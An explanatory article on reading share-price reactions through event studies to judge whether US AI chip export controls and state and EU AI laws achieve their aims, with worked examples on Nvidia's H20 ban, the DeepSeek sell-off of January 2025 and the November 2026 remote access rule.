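# Reading market reactions to AI policy announcements as forecasts of their real effect

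## How AI policy reaches share prices

Since 2019 governments have tried to steer artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through export controls and regulation. The United States has restricted exports of the chips that train and run AI models, while the European Union and several American states have passed laws that set duties for the companies building those models. Many of the firms involved are publicly traded, and their share prices can move within minutes of an announcement. Commentators commonly take a fall in a chipmaker's shares as evidence that an export control will have a real effect, and little movement as evidence that it won't.

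Economists measure such moves with an event study, which estimates the effect of news on a firm's value from its share price around the date of the news. The measurement is fairly routine, but the result is harder to interpret because a share price is a forecast of profits, and governments adopt chip controls and AI laws mostly to protect national security or public safety.

### From news to price

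A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. The price an investor will pay for it depends on how large she expects those profits to be, how soon she expects them and how sure she is of them. A dollar due in ten years is worth less to her than one due next month, and a risky dollar is worth less than a safe one, so she discounts, or marks down, profits that are distant or uncertain. The share price is roughly the sum of all the profits investors expect, after discounting each one.

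News therefore moves a share price only by changing expectations of profits or risk. If every investor has been certain of a chip ban for months, the price need not move on the day the government publishes it. A ban's duration matters as much as its severity. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* how the US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. To price the ban in April, an investor had to estimate both how much Nvidia earned from the chip and how long the ban would last, since three months of lost sales cost far less than the permanent loss of a market.

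An invented example shows how an event study handles this. A chip designer is worth $200 billion. On Tuesday a government bans sales of its best chip to one large country, and the designer's shares fall 5%. The stock market also fell that day, and judging by how these shares usually follow the market, they would have fallen 1% without the ban. The abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return expected without the news, is therefore −4%. On Wednesday the shares rise 1% when they would normally have risen 2%, so the abnormal return is −1%. Adding the two days gives a cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −5%, a loss of about $10 billion in market value.

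The two days are the event window, and the index or set of factors used to predict the ordinary return is the benchmark. Real studies often use longer windows. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, follows share prices from ten days before an announcement to twenty days after it.

If no other news affected the share price, the $10 billion is what investors think the ban will cost the designer, beyond any loss they had already expected. It doesn't measure how many chips the banned country will go without, because that country may have stockpiled them or have a domestic firm ready to make something nearly as good.

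### Who earns what from AI chips

Export controls most directly affect chip designers such as Nvidia and its American rival AMD. These companies pay others to manufacture their processors, then sell them to cloud companies and AI developers. An export control takes away customers, and the damage depends on the designer's exposure, meaning how much of its business the policy affects. Designers can recover some of those sales by making a weaker chip that stays just under the legal limit. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, describes how Nvidia did this with one model after another.

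Foundries manufacture the chips that other companies design. The largest is Taiwan's TSMC. Equipment makers, such as the Dutch company ASML and the American company Applied Materials, sell foundries their machines. A ban on selling finished chips affects foundries and equipment makers indirectly, by reducing their orders, but a ban on selling machines affects equipment makers directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014, when China launched its national chip policy, to $6.8 billion in 2021. They then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, not counting sales that passed through other countries.

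US hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large cloud data centres, buy AI chips and earn money by renting out computing power and selling AI services. A control on sales to China may therefore not harm them, and when chips are scarce it may help them get chips sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, requires exporters seeking to sell certain chips to China to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Later the same year, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for advanced chips going to five countries but exempted companies with American parents, provided that exporters report the shipments. The Nation Thailand's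 *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) suggested that the exemption could give US cloud firms an advantage over other data centre operators in Thailand.

Chinese AI developers and cloud companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu make their money from cloud services, advertising and online retail. Chips are an input for them, so export controls raise their costs or limit what they can offer. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China, because those chips never entered the country.

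Export controls affect Chinese chipmakers in two opposite ways. A control on American chips removes their strongest competitor from their home market and makes them substitute suppliers, firms that could replace the withheld goods. But a control on chipmaking machines and foundry services makes it harder for them to produce chips good enough to sell. SMIC, China's leading foundry, is both a substitute supplier and a target, a firm that the US government wants to cut off from technology, so its share price reflects both effects. Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, is one of the most important targets, but it has no publicly traded shares, so an event study cannot measure how investors react to its prospects.

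AI policy can also affect the owners of data centres in third countries, who house or buy AI chips and rent the capacity to tenants, some of them Chinese. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reported that Chinese companies use such centres in Malaysia and Thailand to train models. An owner there loses rent if its Chinese tenants leave, and loses more if its next shipment of chips has to wait for a licence.

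### Export controls

According to the Congressional Research Service, the stated aims of American chip controls since 2018 are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, to curtail its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them, and to sustain the American lead. The central worry is military use of commercial AI. Policy effectiveness means how far a policy achieves its stated aim, not what it costs the firms it affects, so the relevant evidence is how much computing power Chinese developers can use, how good China's own chips are and how wide the American lead remains. The aims can also conflict. Some parties lobbying Congress want looser controls because sales to China support American competitiveness and may keep Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers. Others reply that these sales fill gaps in China's own production.

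The older instrument is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations to which firms may export controlled US goods only with a licence. When BIS adds a company, every firm that had been selling to it becomes an affected supplier and must apply for permission to continue. In 2020 BIS used the foreign-produced direct product rule to extend US controls to any firm in the world that made chips for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment, including manufacturers in Taiwan.

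Listing companies by name also leaves gaps. Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor after the sale, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. In September 2025, BIS tried to narrow such gaps by extending the controls to affiliates of listed firms, but it suspended the new rule within weeks. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

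In October 2022 BIS added a different kind of control, which requires a licence for any chip above a performance threshold to go to China, whoever the buyer is. The first version depended partly on how fast chips can pass data to one another. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS extended the control to both chips by using two other measures. These were total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of each operation, and performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's size. Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20.

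Both instruments require a licence application, so they are less strict than the "bans" described in headlines. BIS may review applications with a presumption of denial, with a presumption of approval, or case by case. Companies on the Entity List can still buy goods under licence. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. US approval does not guarantee sales, however. After the US government cleared Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

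The January 2026 change falls in this middle ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the more powerful H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers. Investors can learn from the rule the most Nvidia could sell to China, but they have to guess how much it will sell.

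The November 2026 rule covers rented computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre giving Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is only about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which make up a good part of Chinese internet companies' AI use. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of Donald Trump's second term.

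### AI laws

AI laws affect profits differently, because they let a developer sell to almost anyone but require it to test, document and report or face fines. Compliance costs money and may delay a product. It may also protect large firms, which can afford lawyers more easily than smaller rivals.

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits a few, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the largest of these models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines on model developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while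 protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation.

The American state laws are narrower and focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison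 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that New York's law covers, so if such a law moves share prices, the fines are unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers these laws most plainly concern, were privately held when California and New York acted in 2025, so any reaction had to show up in the shares of listed companies that own stakes in them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet. Judged by their stated aims, the laws would be effective if they led to safer models, fewer serious incidents and better public knowledge of the risks.

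### The main announcements, 2019 to 2026

For export controls up to September 2025 the table mostly follows the timeline by Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Announcement | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to sell Huawei controlled US goods |
| May 2020 | BIS widens the foreign-produced direct product rule | Foreign foundries using US technology need a licence to make chips for Huawei |
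| Dec 2020 | BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to China's leading foundry |
| Apr 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Starts the EU legislative process |
| Oct 2022 | BIS issues the first performance-based chip rules | Licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and for advanced chipmaking equipment going to China |
| Oct 2023 | BIS tightens the chip rules | Catches the A800 and H800; adds worldwide licence requirements for some sales to firms with Chinese parents |
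| Dec 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Settles its main terms, including duties for general-purpose models |
| Aug 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Starts the clock on duties that apply in stages |
| Sep 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Stops a stricter frontier safety bill |
| Dec 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Restricts a key component of AI chips; adds 140 entities to the Entity List |
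| Jan 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Sets out a worldwide, three-tier licensing system for AI chips |
| Apr 2025 | US government requires a licence for the H20 | Halts Nvidia's main China product |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Drops the three-tier system; BIS also warns against using Huawei's Ascend chips |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | US government clears the H20 and AMD's MI308 for China | Sales may resume, with 15% of proceeds going to the US government |
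| Aug 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Developers must document their models and manage the most serious risks |
| Sep 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule; California enacts SB 53 | Extends Entity List controls to affiliates of listed firms; first US state law on frontier AI safety |
| Nov 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule; European Commission proposes delaying high-risk duties | Returns to listing firms by name; may postpone part of the AI Act |
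| Dec 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers; New York enacts the RAISE Act | Signals looser chip controls; adds state duties from January 2027 |
| Jan 2026 | BIS revises its licence policy for H200-class chips | Moves applications for China to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | BIS issues guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms | Confirms that sales of advanced chips to them need a licence |
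| Jul 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Nov 2026 | BIS issues the remote access rule; adds Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List | Controls rented computing power and chip exports to five more countries |

An event study needs the date on which investors learned the news, and official records are a poor guide to it. The October 2022 rules appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 13 October, six days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced them. The Congressional Research Service's timeline puts the H20 control in May 2025, although the same report cites an Nvidia filing dated 9 April. The remote access rule has three possible dates. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday 15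 November; Morrison Foerster and The Straits Times give Monday 16 November; and the rule took effect on Thursday 19 November. An event window that opened on Thursday would miss the first three days of US trading on the news.

Some announcements contained little new information. The remote access rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had never enforced and had disowned eighteen months earlier. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap that the May 2026 guidance was supposed to close had ever existed. If they were right, the guidance restated the law, and anything investors learned from it was about how strictly BIS meant to enforce existing rules.

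## Deciding in advance what each result would mean

People can fit almost any price movement to a view they already hold. If Nvidia's shares fall after a new export control, someone who favors the control can say it is working, and if they barely move, he can say investors expected it. An analyst can guard against this by writing down, before she looks at any prices, which shares should rise or fall if the policy works and which should if it doesn't. She should also choose the firms and the event window then, because choosing them afterwards lets her keep the ones that support her view.

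### Cost to suppliers and denial to targets

An export control denies chips to Chinese targets and costs American suppliers the profit on lost sales. A supplier's share price is evidence about that lost profit, but people often treat it as evidence about whether the control keeps chips from its targets.

A chip designer's loss from an export ban can differ completely from China's. Suppose a designer sells 100,000 chips a year to China at a profit of $10,000 each. If chips are scarce and other customers will take all 100,000 at the same price, a ban costs the designer nothing and China loses every chip. If nobody else wants them and Chinese buyers find an equally good domestic chip, the designer loses $1 billion a year and China loses nothing.

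Huawei's phone chips come close to the second case. Huawei used to rely on the American company Qualcomm for advanced phone chips, then worked with SMIC to make its own. *Collateral Damage*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Qualcomm could lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 as a result. Retaliation can also raise the cost to American companies without denying China any more technology. In May 2023 China barred the American memory maker Micron from parts of its infrastructure, which hurt Micron but didn't deprive China of anything it wanted to buy.

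### One control, four hypotheses

Suppose that, without warning, the US government requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any Chinese company, whether the chips will run in China or in a data centre elsewhere, and announces that it will refuse most applications. The control does not cover chipmaking machines. Investors might expect the control to deny China the technology, or they might expect Chinese firms to evade it by smuggling chips or renting them under another company's name. They might instead think that it will deny China the technology but also speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, or that Washington is using it as leverage and will trade it away within months.

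The table gives the abnormal return to expect for each group of firms if investors come to believe each hypothesis. A zero means a move too small to detect.

| Hypothesis | US chipmakers | US hyperscalers | Chinese AI developers | Chinese chipmakers | Third-country data-centre owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | −, or 0 if they can resell the chips | 0 or + | − | + | − |
| Evasion | 0 or small − | 0 | Small − | 0 or small + | 0 or + |
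| Denial with faster substitution | Larger − | 0 or + | −, but smaller | Larger + | − |
| Bargaining chip | Small − | 0 | 0 or small − | 0 | 0 or small − |

If the control denies China the technology, US chipmakers lose their Chinese customers, though selling the chips elsewhere can reduce the loss, even to zero. If Chinese firms evade the control, the chipmakers keep most of the revenue because someone still pays for the smuggled chips. They lose only a little to compliance costs and possible penalties. Substitution hurts them most, because customers who have switched to Chinese chips may not come back even if the control ends, and Chinese chipmakers may later compete with US chipmakers in other countries. CSIS adds that a company with less revenue has less to spend on research, which could weaken it further.

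The bargaining-chip hypothesis differs from denial mainly in the size of the price fall it implies. Take a chipmaker worth 30 times its annual profit, a tenth of which it earns in China. Losing China for good would cut its value by about 10%. Losing China for three months would cost it 2.5% of one year's profit, which is less than 0.1% of its value. A fall of several per cent therefore means that investors expect either the control to last a long time or a short control to do some lasting damage.

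Export controls affect US hyperscalers mainly through the price and supply of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that without controls, chips would flow to China until prices evened out, rising for American companies and falling for Chinese ones. If so, a control that really removes Chinese demand should make chips cheaper or quicker to get for Microsoft or Amazon, though any gain would be small next to the rest of their business. Evasion leaves Chinese demand in place, and a control that lasts a few months only postpones it. Substitution brings the same early benefit as denial, but cheap Chinese chips could eventually help rival cloud companies.

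Chinese AI developers suffer most under denial, since they have to train smaller models or pay more for the chips they can get. Under evasion they get the chips but pay middlemen, and that extra cost can matter. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls remain effective despite smuggling because they make China's AI development much more expensive. Evasion and denial therefore differ in degree. If substitutes arrive quickly, the developers' losses end sooner, and if the control is a bargaining chip, they can use their stockpiled chips until it ends.

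A chip shortage would show up more clearly in the share prices of Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, whose main business is AI models, than in those of Alibaba and Tencent, which earn most of their money from other businesses.

Chinese chipmakers gain customers who can no longer buy American chips, and they gain more if those customers' money and engineering help them improve faster. The Cipher Brief reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies in an effort to make the country largely self-sufficient. If buyers evade the control, most still get the Nvidia chips they prefer, and the higher price pushes only a few towards domestic ones. Buyers who expect the control to end within months have good reason to wait rather than rewrite their software for a Huawei chip.

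Data-centre owners in third countries lose Chinese tenants under both kinds of denial. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes this danger for Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese AI demand. Evasion could help the owners, because Chinese companies that cannot import chips may pay more to rent them through intermediaries. A short-lived control would cost the owners a few months' rent at most.

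### Which patterns separate the hypotheses

The share prices of Chinese AI developers and third-country owners are the most useful for telling whether investors expect the control to deny chips to Chinese users or to be evaded. If both groups' shares fall sharply, investors expect the control to work. If the developers' shares hold steady and the third-country owners' shares rise, investors expect the chips to reach Chinese users by another route.

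A small fall in a US chipmaker's share price is consistent with very different levels of Chinese access to chips. For the chipmaker that earns a tenth of its profit in China, a drop of 5% could mean that half the chips will get to China anyway, or that the company will resell half of them elsewhere at the same price. It could also mean that investors had already given the export control an even chance, so half the loss was in the share price before the announcement.

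The Chinese developers' share prices help test the resale explanation. If the chipmaker resells the chips to American customers, China still loses them, so the developers' shares should fall by the full amount. These prices don't help distinguish evasion from anticipation, because both shrink the fall in the developers' shares as well as the chipmaker's. To tell those two apart, the analyst has to look at earlier dates on which rumours of the control may have moved both groups' shares.

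Resale and anticipation are both realistic. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports that Brian Colello, a strategist at the research company Morningstar, thought in January 2025 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. In such a market, a company barred from selling a chip to one buyer can sell it to another. But a chip designed specially for China may be harder to sell elsewhere, and CSIS reports that suppliers affected by the October 2022 controls were not finding new buyers. As for anticipation, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, and had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. A ban announced the following week might hardly have moved Nvidia's shares, even if it worked well.

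The evasion and bargaining-chip explanations are also hard to tell apart on the day of the announcement, since both predict small price moves nearly everywhere. Later news separates them better. If investors see the control as a bargaining chip, the same shares should react to progress or failure in trade talks. If investors expect evasion, the shares should react to smuggling prosecutions and to new rules on checking tenants.

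Denial with faster substitution is harder to distinguish from denial without it, because the signs are the same in every column. A rise in a Chinese chipmaker's share price fits both. An American official could take the rise as proof that China has lost access to Nvidia, a critic could take it as proof that the controls are creating Nvidia's future competitor, and both could be right.

Adding Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment to the list would help show whether investors expect Chinese chipmakers to produce more chips or only to charge more for them. If China's foundries cannot expand, a shortage lets chipmakers charge more for the same number of chips, and equipment makers get few extra orders. If investors expect output to grow, equipment makers' shares should rise too.

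Market moves around the November 2026 remote access rule give a rough example. On Friday 13 November, shortly before BIS issued the rule, investors were already worried about tighter controls because Jensen Huang, a leading critic of strict chip controls, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (China Money Network, 2026) describes heavy selling of Z.AI and MiniMax, while the chipmaker Cambricon rose 1.2%. Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22%, most of it from before Friday. On Tuesday 17 November, the Malaysian data-centre owner YTL Power fell nearly 10%, according to *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (Latiff and Kok, 2026).

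Falling share prices for developers and third-country owners, and rising share prices for chipmakers, match the two denial rows of the table. But the evidence from YTL Power is weaker than it looks. The real rule requires a licence for covered chips going to Malaysia, and analysts at MBSB Bank warned of longer licensing and customer checks at centres that rely on Chinese clients. An owner could lose money from those delays even if Chinese developers found computing power elsewhere.

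By 1 December the rally in China had spread to makers of chipmaking equipment and suppliers of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. This favours the substitution row, but it reflects what investors hoped for. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* were more cautious, saying the effect on China's chip supply would depend on enforcement and on whether domestic manufacturers had enough capacity.

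Memory makers, which joined the rally, are a poor test because they also benefited from a memory shortage that began in 2025. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, links strong results partly to US controls. But the chief executive of CXMT, a memory maker whose revenue had grown more than sevenfold in a year, credited new capacity and high prices during the shortage.

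### The DeepSeek sell-off of 27 January 2025

The best-known market "verdict" on export controls followed a model release, not a policy announcement. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. R1's published scores in mathematics and science roughly matched those of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1-preview. It had said that training the underlying model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

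US share prices did not react much until the following Monday, 27 January, the day after DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia fell 17% that day and lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

Kahn (2025) collected several interpretations that same day in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*. Critics argued that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models despite them. Others thought the controls had backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, had written the week before that limits on chips had pushed Chinese researchers to become more efficient.

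A different reading concerned enforcement. Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the US had never allowed it to buy. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he cited reports of 50,000 chips in total, but of three kinds, some of which had been legal when DeepSeek probably bought them. He argued that the controls were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips that future models would need, not to stop a company from getting tens of thousands.

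Investors may not have been thinking about export controls. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) attributes the fall mainly to DeepSeek's claims about cost. If a company could train and run a leading model so cheaply, forecasts of demand for AI chips were too high everywhere, including in the United States.

Nvidia's share price alone could not show whether the controls had failed, because their failure could have raised or lowered it. If Chinese companies were getting Nvidia's chips despite the controls, Nvidia was earning money from those chips. If Washington gave up on the controls as useless, Nvidia would regain customers. Nvidia would lose only if Washington tightened the controls or if Chinese chips had replaced its own. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, which counts against the second possibility.

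We could distinguish between the readings by looking at other shares. The table compares two of the readings with the raw same-day price changes that Hansen and Alpert and Taboga report.

| Shares | If AI needs less computing power | If the controls have failed | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | − | Unclear | −17.0% |
| US power companies that supply data centres | − | 0 | Vistra −28%, Constellation −21% |
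| US companies that buy AI chips | 0 or + | 0 or − | Meta +1.9%, Amazon +0.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Alphabet −4.2% |
| Chinese cloud companies | + | + | Alibaba +2.9%, Tencent +1.4% |

The power companies' share prices are the most informative. These companies sell electricity in the United States, so an export control on chips barely affects them, but their shares had risen because investors expected data centres to need far more power. Their collapse fits a fall in expected demand for computing. Meta and Amazon rose, which is evidence against the other explanation, that investors feared Chinese competitors would take business from American AI companies, which would then build fewer data centres. Alphabet's fall of 4.2%, on a day when the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, is harder to explain.

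The Chinese shares don't help show which explanation is right, because cheaper AI and failed controls are both good for Alibaba. The European equipment makers' shares don't help either. Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* reports that ASML lost 7% and ASM International 12%, but investors would sell both whether they expected fewer chip orders or feared tighter controls on chipmaking machines.

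In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) sorted American companies by how often generative AI had come up in their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, excluding those that supply it, and measured abnormal returns from the release of R1 to 28 January. Companies that had discussed generative AI gained about 1.2% relative to those that hadn't. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. Value appeared to move from companies that sell AI and its equipment to companies that use it, which is what cheaper AI should cause.

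A second Chinese release supports the same reading. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models but had no comparable cost advantage. If investors had sold Nvidia in 2025 because a Chinese company had caught up despite the controls, they had similar reason to sell it again. Taboga finds that Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35% and 17%. The comparison is imperfect because a strong Chinese model was less of a surprise by then, and because Taboga's figures do not separate either release from other news, which in July 2026 included renewed fighting in the US–Iran war.

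That day, some observers thought investors had misjudged the effect on chip demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed to the Jevons paradox, the tendency to use more of a resource in total when each use requires less of it. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because he expected AI companies to spend any savings on training better models.

Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss on 28 January, then fell another 4.1% on the 29th. FX Empire's *China-US AI War Heats Up* also describes US officials considering tighter limits on Nvidia's exports that week, so the later moves may partly reflect policy news. A year after the sell-off, the shares were near $188, according to AllMind AI's *Here's How Much You'd Be Up If You'd Invested in Nvidia*, compared with $118.42 at the close on 27 January and $142.62 before the fall. That is a gain of about 32% on the price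 before the sell-off, not adjusted for the rise in the market as a whole.

Demand for chips grew as well. According to Taboga, Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reported growth of 103% in the quarter announced that November. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, weekly use grew about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Taboga attributes the growth to lower prices, which encouraged people to use AI more, and to the spread of reasoning models and AI agents, which need more computing for each task. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected chip demand to shrink were wrong. Their mistake isn't evidence that the export controls were working, because most of the readings Kahn collected,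 both for and against the controls, are compatible with a boom in chip sales.

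## Measuring the abnormal return

The price changes quoted above for 27 January 2025 are raw, so they combine the effect of DeepSeek's release with everything else that moved the market that day. Converting them to abnormal returns is simple arithmetic, but the result depends on the dates and benchmark chosen. For a company as large as Nvidia, those choices can change the estimated effect on market value by tens of billions of dollars.

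The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, is a good worked example because the company estimated part of the damage itself. In a regulatory filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the US government had told it on 9 April that exporting the H20 to China would require a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The company expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. Its shares fell about 7% the day after it published the filing.

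### Choosing the dates

The event window should open when investors can first trade on the news. Nvidia's filing is dated 9 April, when the government contacted the company, but Nvidia published it on Tuesday 15 April, after the US stock market had closed. The first full day of US trading on the news was therefore Wednesday 16 April. Opening the window on 9 April would add a week of mostly unrelated price changes. An analyst who suspected a leak could calculate the abnormal returns for that week separately.

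Choosing when to end the window takes judgement. A longer window gives investors time to work through a complicated rule, but it also includes more unrelated news. *The Logic & Limits of Event Studies* (Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, 2018), an article on securities fraud cases, cites two researchers who describe a single day as the typical window but prefer minute-by-minute prices.

The end point can matter even within a day. Nvidia's shares fell 5.7% in after-hours trading on Tuesday (Edwards, 2025, *Global stocks decline as U.S. imposes ban on Nvidia exports to China*). About an hour before Wednesday's close, they were down more than 10%, at $100.45 (FXStreet, 2025, *Nvidia plunges 10% as Tuesday selling picks up steam*). They recovered part of the loss before the close.

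The analyst also needs an estimation period, a stretch of earlier trading days that shows how the shares normally follow the market. It usually covers about a year and stops some weeks before the event, so that leaks and rumours don't affect the estimate. In one of its studies, *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) uses the period from 256 to 31 trading days before the news. More days make the estimate more precise, but only if the company hasn't changed much. Nvidia's sales and customers changed so quickly after 2022 that prices from three years earlier are a poor guide to how its shares behaved in 2025.

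### The market model

The standard way to predict the ordinary return is the market model:

R = a + bRₘ + e

R is the share's return on a given day and Rₘ is the benchmark's return on the same day. The slope b, usually called beta, is the number of percentage points the share tends to move when the benchmark moves by one. The constant a is the share's average return on a day when the benchmark doesn't move, and e is the part of the share's return that the model doesn't explain. The analyst fits a and b to the estimation period by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The fitted slope is the covariance of R and Rₘ divided by the variance of Rₘ.

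She then applies the line to the event window. In symbols, the abnormal return (AR) on each day and the CAR over a window of L days are:

AR = R − (a + bRₘ)

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + AR_L

The published returns for 16 April agree. Insider Monkey's *Why NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Declined on Wednesday* reports that the stock fell 6.87% to $104.49, which implies a previous close of $112.20. *Nvidia stock slides as chip giant warns over US export policies* (Combs, 2025) gives the same closing price and a 2.2% fall in the S&P 500. *U.S. stocks drop as Nvidia slides* (Associated Press, 2025) gives the same figure for the index.

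If a is zero and beta is 1.0, Nvidia's abnormal return was −6.87% + 2.2%, or about −4.7%. This just subtracts the index's return from Nvidia's, as many news reports implicitly do. With a beta of 1.8 instead, Nvidia's expected return is 1.8 × −2.2% = −4.0%, which leaves an abnormal return of only −2.9%. Nvidia's shares have usually moved much more than the market, so −2.9% is more accurate.

Setting a to zero makes little difference over one day, but including a can distort the CAR over a long window. Suppose Nvidia's shares rose 0.2% a day more than market movements explained during a boom year. Over the 31-day window that Liberty Street Economics used, the model would predict an extra gain of about 6%. If the boom ended, the CAR would be about −6% for reasons unrelated to policy.

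Adding daily returns also gives a different result from compounding them. If a share falls 10% and then rises 10%, its daily returns sum to zero, but its owner has lost 1%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recommend sums because compounding penalises volatile shares. When returns are compounded over several months, a single share can appear to have lost value relative to a steadier index even if their average daily returns were the same.

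### When the slope is wrong

When the market moves by its daily average of about 0.05%, even a large error in beta barely changes the abnormal return. But on 16 April the market fell 2.2%, so an error of only 0.1 in Nvidia's beta would change the abnormal return by 0.22 percentage points. That is about $6 billion of Nvidia's market value, more than the whole charge the company announced.

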